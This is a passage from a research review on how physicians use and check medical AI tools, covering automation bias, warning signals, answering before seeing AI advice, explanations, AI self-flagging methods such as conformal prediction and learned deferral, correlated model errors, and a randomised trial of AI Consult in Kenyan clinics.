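In an invented example, a plan with 90% precision and 50% recall would score 64%. If the doctor added all of an AI's suggestions, raising recall to 80% but lowering precision to 80%, the score would rise to 80%. A doctor who recommends only sensible things can therefore still score poorly by leaving out too many others.

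Physicians scored higher when they had access to GPT-5.4 or to any resource they chose, but the gains were modest, and they still scored below leading models alone. Some physicians with access to the AI did not use it. Those who did scored higher, though they may also have been better doctors or had easier cases.

Conversations with GPT-5.4 were short, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans, so just encouraging doctors to chat more might not help. Physicians left out many appropriate recommendations that the AI had made. If they had adopted all its suggestions, including any bad ones, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the advice GPT-5.4 gave in those conversations. The physicians had therefore thought of useful things that the AI had not.

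Wu's trial is good evidence that the doctor and the AI together could have done better than they did, but it may exaggerate how much patients would gain. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up, which a doctor may not think belong in such a plan. The specialists also rated harm to the patient without considering cost, so an extra test could improve a plan's score even if few clinics would pay for it.

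Doctors in the planted-error experiments mostly trusted the AI too much, whereas these physicians trusted it too little. When the tool is accurate, trusting it too little can cause more errors than trusting it too much. In the example at the start of this section, the doctor gets about six cases wrong by rejecting the AI's right answers and about three by accepting its wrong ones. Guo's lung pathologists showed the same imbalance, and staff in some Kenyan clinics ignored an AI's warnings about real patients.

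### What written cases leave out

In most of these trials, someone had already written up the patient's case. Goh and colleagues warn that their 2024 result does not justify using LLMs for diagnosis without a physician's oversight, partly because clinicians had selected and summarised the information. A doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, and neither the doctor nor the AI can consider a symptom the doctor never asks about.

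Researchers can also reveal part of the diagnosis when they write up a case. In the chest-pain study, physicians had to read the patient's heart tracing themselves, and some seem to have missed a subtle abnormality. GPT-4 could not view images at the time, so the researchers gave it a written description of the abnormality. Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains why its advice helped, because the patient's overall risk category would have been the same without the finding. Wu and colleagues added clarifying details to their cases, which may have raised the scores of both the physicians and the AI.

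Patients' wishes and circumstances affect which plan is right. The 2025 treatment trial gives the example of a 2-centimetre lump found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy might be best for someone who is unlikely to return, and a scan for someone who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure. If the patient has only a short time to live, repeated imaging may be enough. An AI that can estimate the chance of cancer still needs this information to choose a plan. A scoring guide can reward an answer only for taking account of preferences that are written into the case.

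These omissions probably favour the AI, and the written format may too, since LLMs learn from text that includes many written cases. But the trial conditions also helped the doctors. Everett's clinicians spent more than ten minutes on each case with no patients waiting, and a tired doctor halfway through a full clinic might do worse than their 75%. The AI's lead in written cases could shrink or grow in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of what happened to patients.

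The participants also had no responsibility for a patient. They could add another test to a written plan in a few words, but a doctor in a clinic has to explain the test, deal with an unclear result and answer for any harm that follows. A responsible doctor might therefore decline some of the advice that looks wrongly ignored in an experiment.

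## Experiments on helping doctors catch errors

Researchers have tried to help doctors catch an AI tool's errors by warning them about doubtful outputs, asking for their own answer first, or explaining the AI's reasoning. The most informative tests report results separately for right and wrong advice, because doctors can also catch more errors just by rejecting more of the tool's advice.

### Warning signals

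In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians followed planted errors despite their training in AI. The same researchers then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that the physicians could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

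One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to set realistic expectations. That group also saw a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three LLMs from different companies. According to the trial's registration, the light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three models were 100% confident, and orange otherwise.

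Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, errors in three of six recommendations lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the warnings may undo about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval includes effects too small to matter.

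The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the warning helped only where the advice was wrong, the gain on those three cases was about 15 points. But red lights may also have discouraged physicians from following some good advice, in which case the gain on the wrong advice was larger and was partly offset by losses on the correct advice. If a tool's advice is wrong only 5% of the time, a 15-point gain on the wrong advice raises the average score by only 0.75 points, and a one-point loss on the correct advice would more than cancel it. The trial also tested the stated accuracy and the traffic light together, so they may not have contributed equally.

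### When the warning is wrong

Planted errors may make such a warning look better than it would be in a clinic. One of the three rating models in the registered plan was GPT-5.1, which also powers ChatGPT-5.1. It may detect an error that researchers inserted but rate its own mistake as correct. If ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 90% and GPT-5.1 rates its own wrong answer at 100%, the other two models' ratings must average below 85% to turn the light red.

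A missing warning can also make doctors check less. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors and doctors catch 60 of them without a warning signal. With the signal, they catch 90% of the errors it marks but only 20% of the others, because the lack of a warning reassures them. If the signal marks 70 of the errors, doctors catch 69 in total. If it marks only 40, they catch 48, which is fewer than with no signal. With these invented figures, the signal helps only if it marks at least 58 of the errors.

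In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's stated accuracy is misleading. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All the participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

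The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed. Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. They became less confident in these first answers as the AI got worse, although the answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it had no comparison group that saw an accurate figure or no figure.

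### Answering before seeing the AI

Once a plausible answer is on the screen, people find it harder to think of another, which AHRQ calls functional fixedness. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept an answer. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 online workers looked at photos of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

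Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
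| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. The table implies that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with the forcing designs and 72% without them, so the designs helped people catch more errors but probably also led them to use less of the AI's good advice. On cases the AI got wrong, people with the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

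Clinical tests have been less encouraging. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered first got 52% right in the block where the AI was always wrong, compared with 65% for those who saw its advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that answering first helped. Those who answered first had been more accurate before they saw the AI's diagnoses, so they gave up correct answers afterward. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study of 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

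Doctors who give their own answer before seeing the AI's can notice a disagreement, but that doesn't tell them who is right. In the Imperial College simulation, the AI's unsafe doses were so extreme that noticing the disagreement was often enough to recognize the error. A doctor who hears a faint murmur when the AI reports "normal" has less evidence for deciding which is right.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. In the experiment, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photos, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Once both groups had seen the same information, their accuracy differed by only 2 percentage points, well within chance. But the share of physicians classed as fully deferential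 was 19 points higher in the group that saw the AI's answer and an LLM's explanation first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

That conclusion needs better evidence. The study had eight versions, each seen by about 19 physicians, so 19 points is roughly four people. It also counted physicians as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time, and each saw only two or three images with wrong advice. At that rate, about three in four physicians who ignored the AI would still count as deferential.

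The low starting accuracy also weakens the study's most reassuring result. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians. But clinicians got few of those images right to begin with, so the study was a poor test of whether incorrect assistance would make them abandon correct answers.

### Explanations

An explanation can reduce over-reliance on AI if checking it is easier than working out the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this by varying the effort required. When the task was harder, people given explanations used them and followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Paying a bonus for correct work also reduced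 over-reliance, which supports the view that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make.

Many explanations from medical AI do not make its answers much easier to check. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced the AI, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. A false explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the citations did in Chanda's dermatology experiment.

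*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of advice from GPT-4. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 written cases with scans. A control group worked without an LLM. The last column below covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

| Form of advice | GPT-4 alone correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
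|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists spot flawed advice. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly when the AI was right, by persuading radiologists to accept its answer. GPT-4 also made slightly fewer errors when asked to reason step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was not significant in the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong.

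When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the list of five, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of a sixth possibility. Doctors often work from such lists themselves, so a familiar format is not necessarily safe.

Explanations that point to part of an image can have a similar effect. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that when the AI was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with these explanations and 85.3% with more general ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. They also spent less time considering the advice when the explanation pointed to part of the image.

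A persuasive explanation may still raise average accuracy. Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who judged whether moles were cancerous. An LLM's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. A prediction with only a confidence level raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. By these figures, the explanation gives better average accuracy than the prediction alone unless the AI is wrong more than about 42% of the time. Average accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, though, because a missed melanoma is much worse than a needless appointment.

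Physicians in that study did best when shown only a prediction and its confidence level, and worst with the LLM's explanation, but the 8-point difference could easily be chance. With the explanation, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, which could help them know when to ask a colleague. Specialists may gain more from explanations written in their own terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7%, although 20 of them got worse.

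Showing the AI's confidence is easier than explaining its answer, but there is little evidence that it helps. In the meal experiment, workers who saw a message with the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Planted errors in routine work

Airport security screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert, screening software can insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. This lets screeners see weapons more often, gives them feedback and measures how many they catch.

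Evans and colleagues slipped old mammograms into a radiology service's normal work, which shows that planting cases is practical. The radiologists were not using AI, so the study doesn't show that planted cases make people better at checking a tool. On average, each radiologist saw fewer than four of the planted cancers over nine months. At that rate, planted errors can be used to measure doctors' attention but probably won't restore it.

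It also measures the share of errors caught much faster for a department than for one doctor. Estimating that share to within about 10 percentage points takes about 100 results. If each doctor gets two planted errors a week, 50 doctors produce that many results in a week, but one doctor needs about a year. Early results would therefore be a poor basis for ranking or disciplining doctors, because the differences between them would mostly be due to chance.

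Draft notes are a good place to try this. Most experiments have neglected errors of omission, and software can plant one in a draft note just by deleting one of the patient's complaints. The software would have to restore the original text before the note entered the patient's record.

### Effect, time and acceptance

These experiments measured different things, so their effects can't be ranked on one scale. The remedies also take different amounts of the doctor's time.

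| Remedy | Main result | Extra work for the doctor | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signal | Scores 7.6 points higher with half the advice wrong | Reading a number and a colour | Written cases |
| Own answer first | Less over-reliance among online workers, no clear benefit for doctors | Doing the whole task first | Photos and recordings |
| Step-by-step explanation | Better accuracy, but wrong advice followed as often | Reading about 190 words instead of 63 | Written cases with scans |
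| Planted errors | Not tested as a way to improve the checking of AI | Reviewing the planted cases | Routine mammogram reading without AI |

*Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) notes that having clinicians analyze cases independently reduces the efficiency AI could offer. A hospital could require independent analysis for one case in ten and keep most of the time saved. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent answers may also help doctors keep their skills.

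People often dislike the designs that best protect them from AI errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier findings that the most effective forcing designs tended to be frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, people who liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose a design based on a satisfaction survey could therefore end up with a less safe one.

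Patients may be easier to persuade. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations were wary of doctors using AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor assessed the case before seeing the AI's output.

Warning signals fit most easily into a busy clinic, but the trial by Qazi and colleagues planned only one session of about 75 minutes. That is too short to show whether physicians would stop looking at the orange lights after seeing hundreds of them beside correct answers.

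## Tests of whether AI can flag its own errors

A warning helps a doctor only if it appears on the outputs that are wrong. If a tool could reliably identify its doubtful outputs, people could check only those and save much of the time they spend checking.

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. It flags 2,000 cases as doubtful, and these include 350 of the errors. The other 150 are among the 8,000 cases that nobody checks, so 1.9% of the unchecked cases are wrong. If the tool had flagged 2,000 cases at random, those cases would have included only about 100 of the errors, and about 5% of the unchecked cases would be wrong.

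Flagging also gives reviewers more reason to stay alert, because about one in six flagged cases contains an error, compared with one in 20 overall. But reviewers won't catch all 350 flagged errors. If they catch 80%, another 70 get through, for a total of 220. Checking all 10,000 cases equally well would let through only 100 errors, but would take five times as much work.

### Confidence, calibration and coverage

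Most flagging methods start with a confidence score. The tool answers if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the tool answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 1.9%. A higher threshold usually lowers both, so a hospital has to decide how much extra checking a lower error rate is worth.

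To flag its own errors, a tool must give wrong answers lower confidence scores than right ones. Calibration, here the match between a tool's confidence and how often it is right, does not ensure this. A tool that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. A tool whose confidence is always 20 points too high can still flag its errors well if the wrong answers score lower.

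The easiest way to get a confidence score from an LLM is to ask how confident it is. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models that can read images. The models judged whether 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Some slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and others from healthy volunteers. On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate to 5%, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. When the error limit was 10%, the best model could answer 24.4% of the slices and the others at most 2.5%.

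Confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether it was right. The best model, Gemma-4-12B, averaged 97% confidence when it reported an abnormality, whether or not there was one, and about 90% when it reported none. Every abnormality it reported in a healthy volunteer was a mistake, so in that group it was more confident when it was wrong. Among the patients, it was right more often when it reported an abnormality than when it reported none, so it was more confident when it was right. A hospital that tested the confidence score on one group could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

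These models were fairly small and did poorly at the task, so the result doesn't show that a stronger tool's confidence would be equally useless. A tool that is right 99% of the time meets a 5% error limit without flagging anything.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns such scores into a statistical guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, use the method on medical exam questions. A simple version has four steps:

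1. Collect cases with known answers that the developers did not use to train the tool.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the right answer. A high score means that the tool did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the cut-off about 90% of the way up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th score.
4. For each new patient, list every answer whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

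If the cut-off is 0.8, the tool lists every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 20%. A hospital could accept the diagnosis when the list contains only one and send the patient to a doctor otherwise. The guarantee holds even for a bad tool, which produces longer lists. But it requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they behave as if they were all drawn in random order from the same pool.

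The guarantee holds on average across all patients, so the error rate can be higher among those whom nobody checks. On a yes-or-no question, a list with both answers always contains the right one, so every miss falls on the other patients. If 4,000 of 10,000 patients get both answers, a 90% guarantee still allows 1,000 misses, all among the 6,000 patients who get one answer and go unchecked. The error rate in that group could be almost 17%.

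An average can also hide poor results for some groups. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, studied predictions of death in intensive care. They point out that the lists can meet their target overall but fall short for some patients, such as those with no recorded urine output. Using separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement typically brought the worst-served group 1.9 percentage points closer to the target. When the researchers looked at hospitals one at a time, though, the improvement shrank for all three prediction models and became a loss for one. In pooled figures, 95% coverage at one hospital can offset 85% at another.

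### When the patients change

The guarantee can fail at a new hospital even if the tool works exactly as before. Suppose that 400 of the 8,000 unflagged patients in the first example have had earlier surgery that confuses the tool. It is wrong for 18.5% of them and 1% of the others. At a second hospital, such patients are six times as common:

| Unflagged patients | First hospital: patients | First hospital: errors | Second hospital: patients | Second hospital: errors |
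|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier surgery (1% wrong) | 7,600 | 76 | 5,600 | 56 |
| Earlier surgery (18.5% wrong) | 400 | 74 | 2,400 | 444 |
| Total | 8,000 | 150 (1.9%) | 8,000 | 500 (6.3%) |

The second hospital would see the same number of flags but have more than three times as many unchecked errors. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same problem in a test set, where changing only the mix of diagnoses broke the guarantee. If a hospital knows its mix in advance, it can reweight the calibration cases to match, but this does not correct for images that look different.

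Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested five models trained to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India. Each model gave a list of possible answers that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. The lists did so for 80% to 98% of other patients from the same hospital, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients in Boston. The test was deliberately harsh, because kidney disease was much rarer in Boston and seven of the 24 measurements were missing. But one model still gave a single answer for 99% of the Boston patients, so its output contained almost no sign that it was unreliable for them. To notice such a failure, a hospital has to find out the correct answers for some of its own patients whom the model didn't flag as uncertain.

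### Learning when to defer

A doubtful answer is worth passing to a clinician only if the clinician is likely to do better, so learned deferral compares the AI's accuracy with the clinician's. The best-known example is CoDoC, published in 2023 by researchers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis in each past case. It then estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each confidence score. CoDoC accepts the AI's answer when a new patient's score falls where the AI does better, typically near the top or bottom of the range. Otherwise, a clinician reads the scan without AI.

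In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) prove that this rule is the best possible one based on the score, for a given weighting of missed disease against false alarms. The proof assumes we know exactly how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at each score, but CoDoC has to estimate this from past cases, few of which are cancers. CoDoC also sets no upper limit on the error rate.

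On old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual system of two readers and an arbiter, without missing more cancers, and cut the readers' work by two thirds. For chest X-rays of people who might have tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms with three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues calculated that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have significantly improved the other two. All these results come from simulations that used past readings and assumed that radiologists would read just as well if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

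In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learned deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, and a system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better. When the system could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with only 38.2% of cases sent to a radiologist.

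A version given only the name of the disease being asked about did equally well, so the gain seems to have come from learning who is better at which disease, not from spotting doubtful X-rays. A hospital could write such a rule on a sheet of paper, but it would need readings from its own staff because Sun and colleagues treated up to ten radiologists as one average reader.

### LLMs often answer when they should abstain

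Machcha and colleagues removed essential details from medical exam questions and gave LLMs the option to abstain. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain, and using larger models or more elaborate instructions helped little. Adding the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty more than removing the essential details did. Part of that increase may come from having one more answer over which to spread probability.

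Encouraging models to abstain can replace one error with another. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test on psychiatric cases, models were free to abstain, but most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that experts considered too incomplete to diagnose. One model made fewer of these unsafe diagnoses but also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that contained enough information.

When a case is incomplete, an AI may need to ask the patient another question before deferring to a doctor. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore tests asking and deferring as separate choices. It does not score any deferral as correct, because there is no clinically validated standard for when an AI should defer.

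Even well-chosen abstentions can do harm. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues asked clinicians to treat imaginary patients with acute respiratory failure, and withheld the AI predictions that were likely to mislead. This reduced the damage from bad advice, but clinicians more often failed to give a treatment that the patient needed. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), these clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the AI's abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment assumed a system that could identify the harmful predictions, so bad flagging cannot explain the result.

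### Unanimous wrong answers

Another way to detect uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, but 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Checking for agreement cannot flag these errors, because the wrong answers are as unanimous as the right ones.

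The researchers then had their system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Depending on the question set, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% where it had been right. At those rates, the method would flag between 14 and 27 of the 100 errors on the MedQA questions, along with 21 to 36 correct answers. This is much better than chance, but it would miss most of the errors.

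Wang and colleagues combined this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. They set the threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test, which limits the error rate among the answers the system gives. The method counts the errors above each possible threshold on questions with known answers, and accepts a threshold only if a true error rate above the limit would be very unlikely to produce so few errors. With a limit of 15%, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

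A 15% limit is too loose for most medical uses, and by the rule of three, establishing a 1% limit would take about 300 answers without an error. The guarantee again assumes that future questions resemble the old ones. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions. Leading models would probably make fewer unanimous errors, but agreement still couldn't flag the ones they made.

### Why missing advice is hard to flag

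In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of 1,100 consultation tasks, three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe. By this standard, the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. These figures describe potential harm in selected cases, not injuries to patients.

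More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The strict automatic grader probably inflated this share, but other tests show a similar pattern. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), all six models listed had higher error rates for completeness than for accuracy. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed real hospital stays in stages and had AI systems decide what to do at each stage. The systems failed mostly by omitting urgent actions or settling on a diagnosis too early. At one hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A tool could therefore be rightly confident in its diagnosis even though it had left out a treatment the patient needed days earlier.

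The methods described so far are poorly suited to finding omissions. A confidence score applies to something the tool wrote, so a blood test it left out gets no score. Asking the same question eight times won't reveal the omission if all eight answers leave out the test. Conformal prediction needs a fixed list of possible answers, but a treatment plan can combine dozens of actions. Finding an omission requires an independent idea of what the plan should contain.

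### One AI reviewing another

A second AI can check a plan by making its own and comparing the two. Wu and colleagues tested this with leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some tests, a model revised its own advice. In others, a different model revised it, or one model combined several independent answers.

The gains from adding reviewers depended on a strong model doing the final review, and a badly chosen team could do worse than a single model. With the same final reviewer and the same number of models, teams that mixed models from different companies scored 2.6 points higher on F1 than a model reviewing itself, though severe harm did not necessarily fall by the same amount. Wu and colleagues think the mixed teams did better because their models make partly different mistakes.

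How well AI systems fix their errors also depends on the feedback they get. Chen and colleagues took 150 errors that physicians had identified and let the systems continue after different kinds of feedback. The systems fixed 24.8% of the errors when told only to reject their decision and reconsider, and 73.6% when told the problem, the right action and the reason. But 30.2% of the runs with a full correction then introduced a new potentially unsafe decision, compared with 19.7% after a simple rejection, so a corrected plan needs another check. An AI judge in the same study disagreed with clinicians most about potential harm, the most important judgment for a safety reviewer to get right.

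In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a single LLM played several specialists, who gave separate opinions and then negotiated a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria. But Bokov and colleagues warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view, so they do not treat consensus as evidence of quality.

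### Errors that models share

Suppose two AIs each answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get 500 wrong, and people check only the cases where they disagree. If the errors are unrelated, people check 950 cases and about 25 errors go unnoticed. If the AIs share half their errors, people check 500 cases and 250 errors go unnoticed. The second pair would look more dependable because its AIs disagree less often.

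LLMs share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. More accurate models did so more often, so the problem may not fade as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

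Medical evidence is more encouraging than those tests, which were not about patients. *LiveMedBench* compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst. The average overlap between two models was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 39 shared cases out of 100. A second model could therefore help with many of the first one's worst failures, though far from all.

Doctors and AI may also make the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that an LLM trained largely on human-written text may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians, and recommends testing both on the same cases to measure how much their errors overlap. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, the AI mostly erred on cases that the pathologists also got wrong without it. If a perfect flag had hidden the AI's answer in every case it got wrong, the same pathologists would have reached the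 right diagnosis in at most a third of those cases.

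## Randomised trials in clinics and screening programmes

To find out whether an AI tool helps patients, researchers have to try it in working clinics. In a randomised trial, they randomly choose which patients or clinicians get the tool, then compare patients' outcomes. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them similar in other ways, so a clear difference in health probably comes from the tool. The tool makes mistakes at its usual rate during the trial, so the result reflects those mistakes as well as everything doctors do with its advice.

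Trials are much worse at detecting rare harms. If a tool seriously injures one patient in 5,000, a trial that used it on 5,000 patients would have more than a one in three chance of including no such injury. Even if one occurred, it would be hard to tell apart from the injuries that happen without AI.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult checks the clinician's decisions, whereas most medical AI gives the clinician something to check. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool for its clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

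A clinical officer fills in the patient's electronic record as usual. Each time they finish a section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, an LLM (GPT-4o) checks the entry and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red means a possible danger and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

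Choosing what deserved a red alert was difficult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians may start to ignore alerts if the threshold is too low. Early versions turned red too often over missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

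In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from an alert would also use it on the next patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

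The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Physicians who did not know each patient's group judged the cases.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the AI, and because failure was rare, 0.77 means roughly a 23% lower risk. The interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

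The AI group had the higher raw failure rate but the better adjusted result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose that treatment fails for 4% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and that AI cuts both rates by a quarter. If three quarters of the AI patients but only a quarter of the others attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is about 2.4% with AI and 1.8% without it, even though AI helps at both clinics. In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very imprecise.

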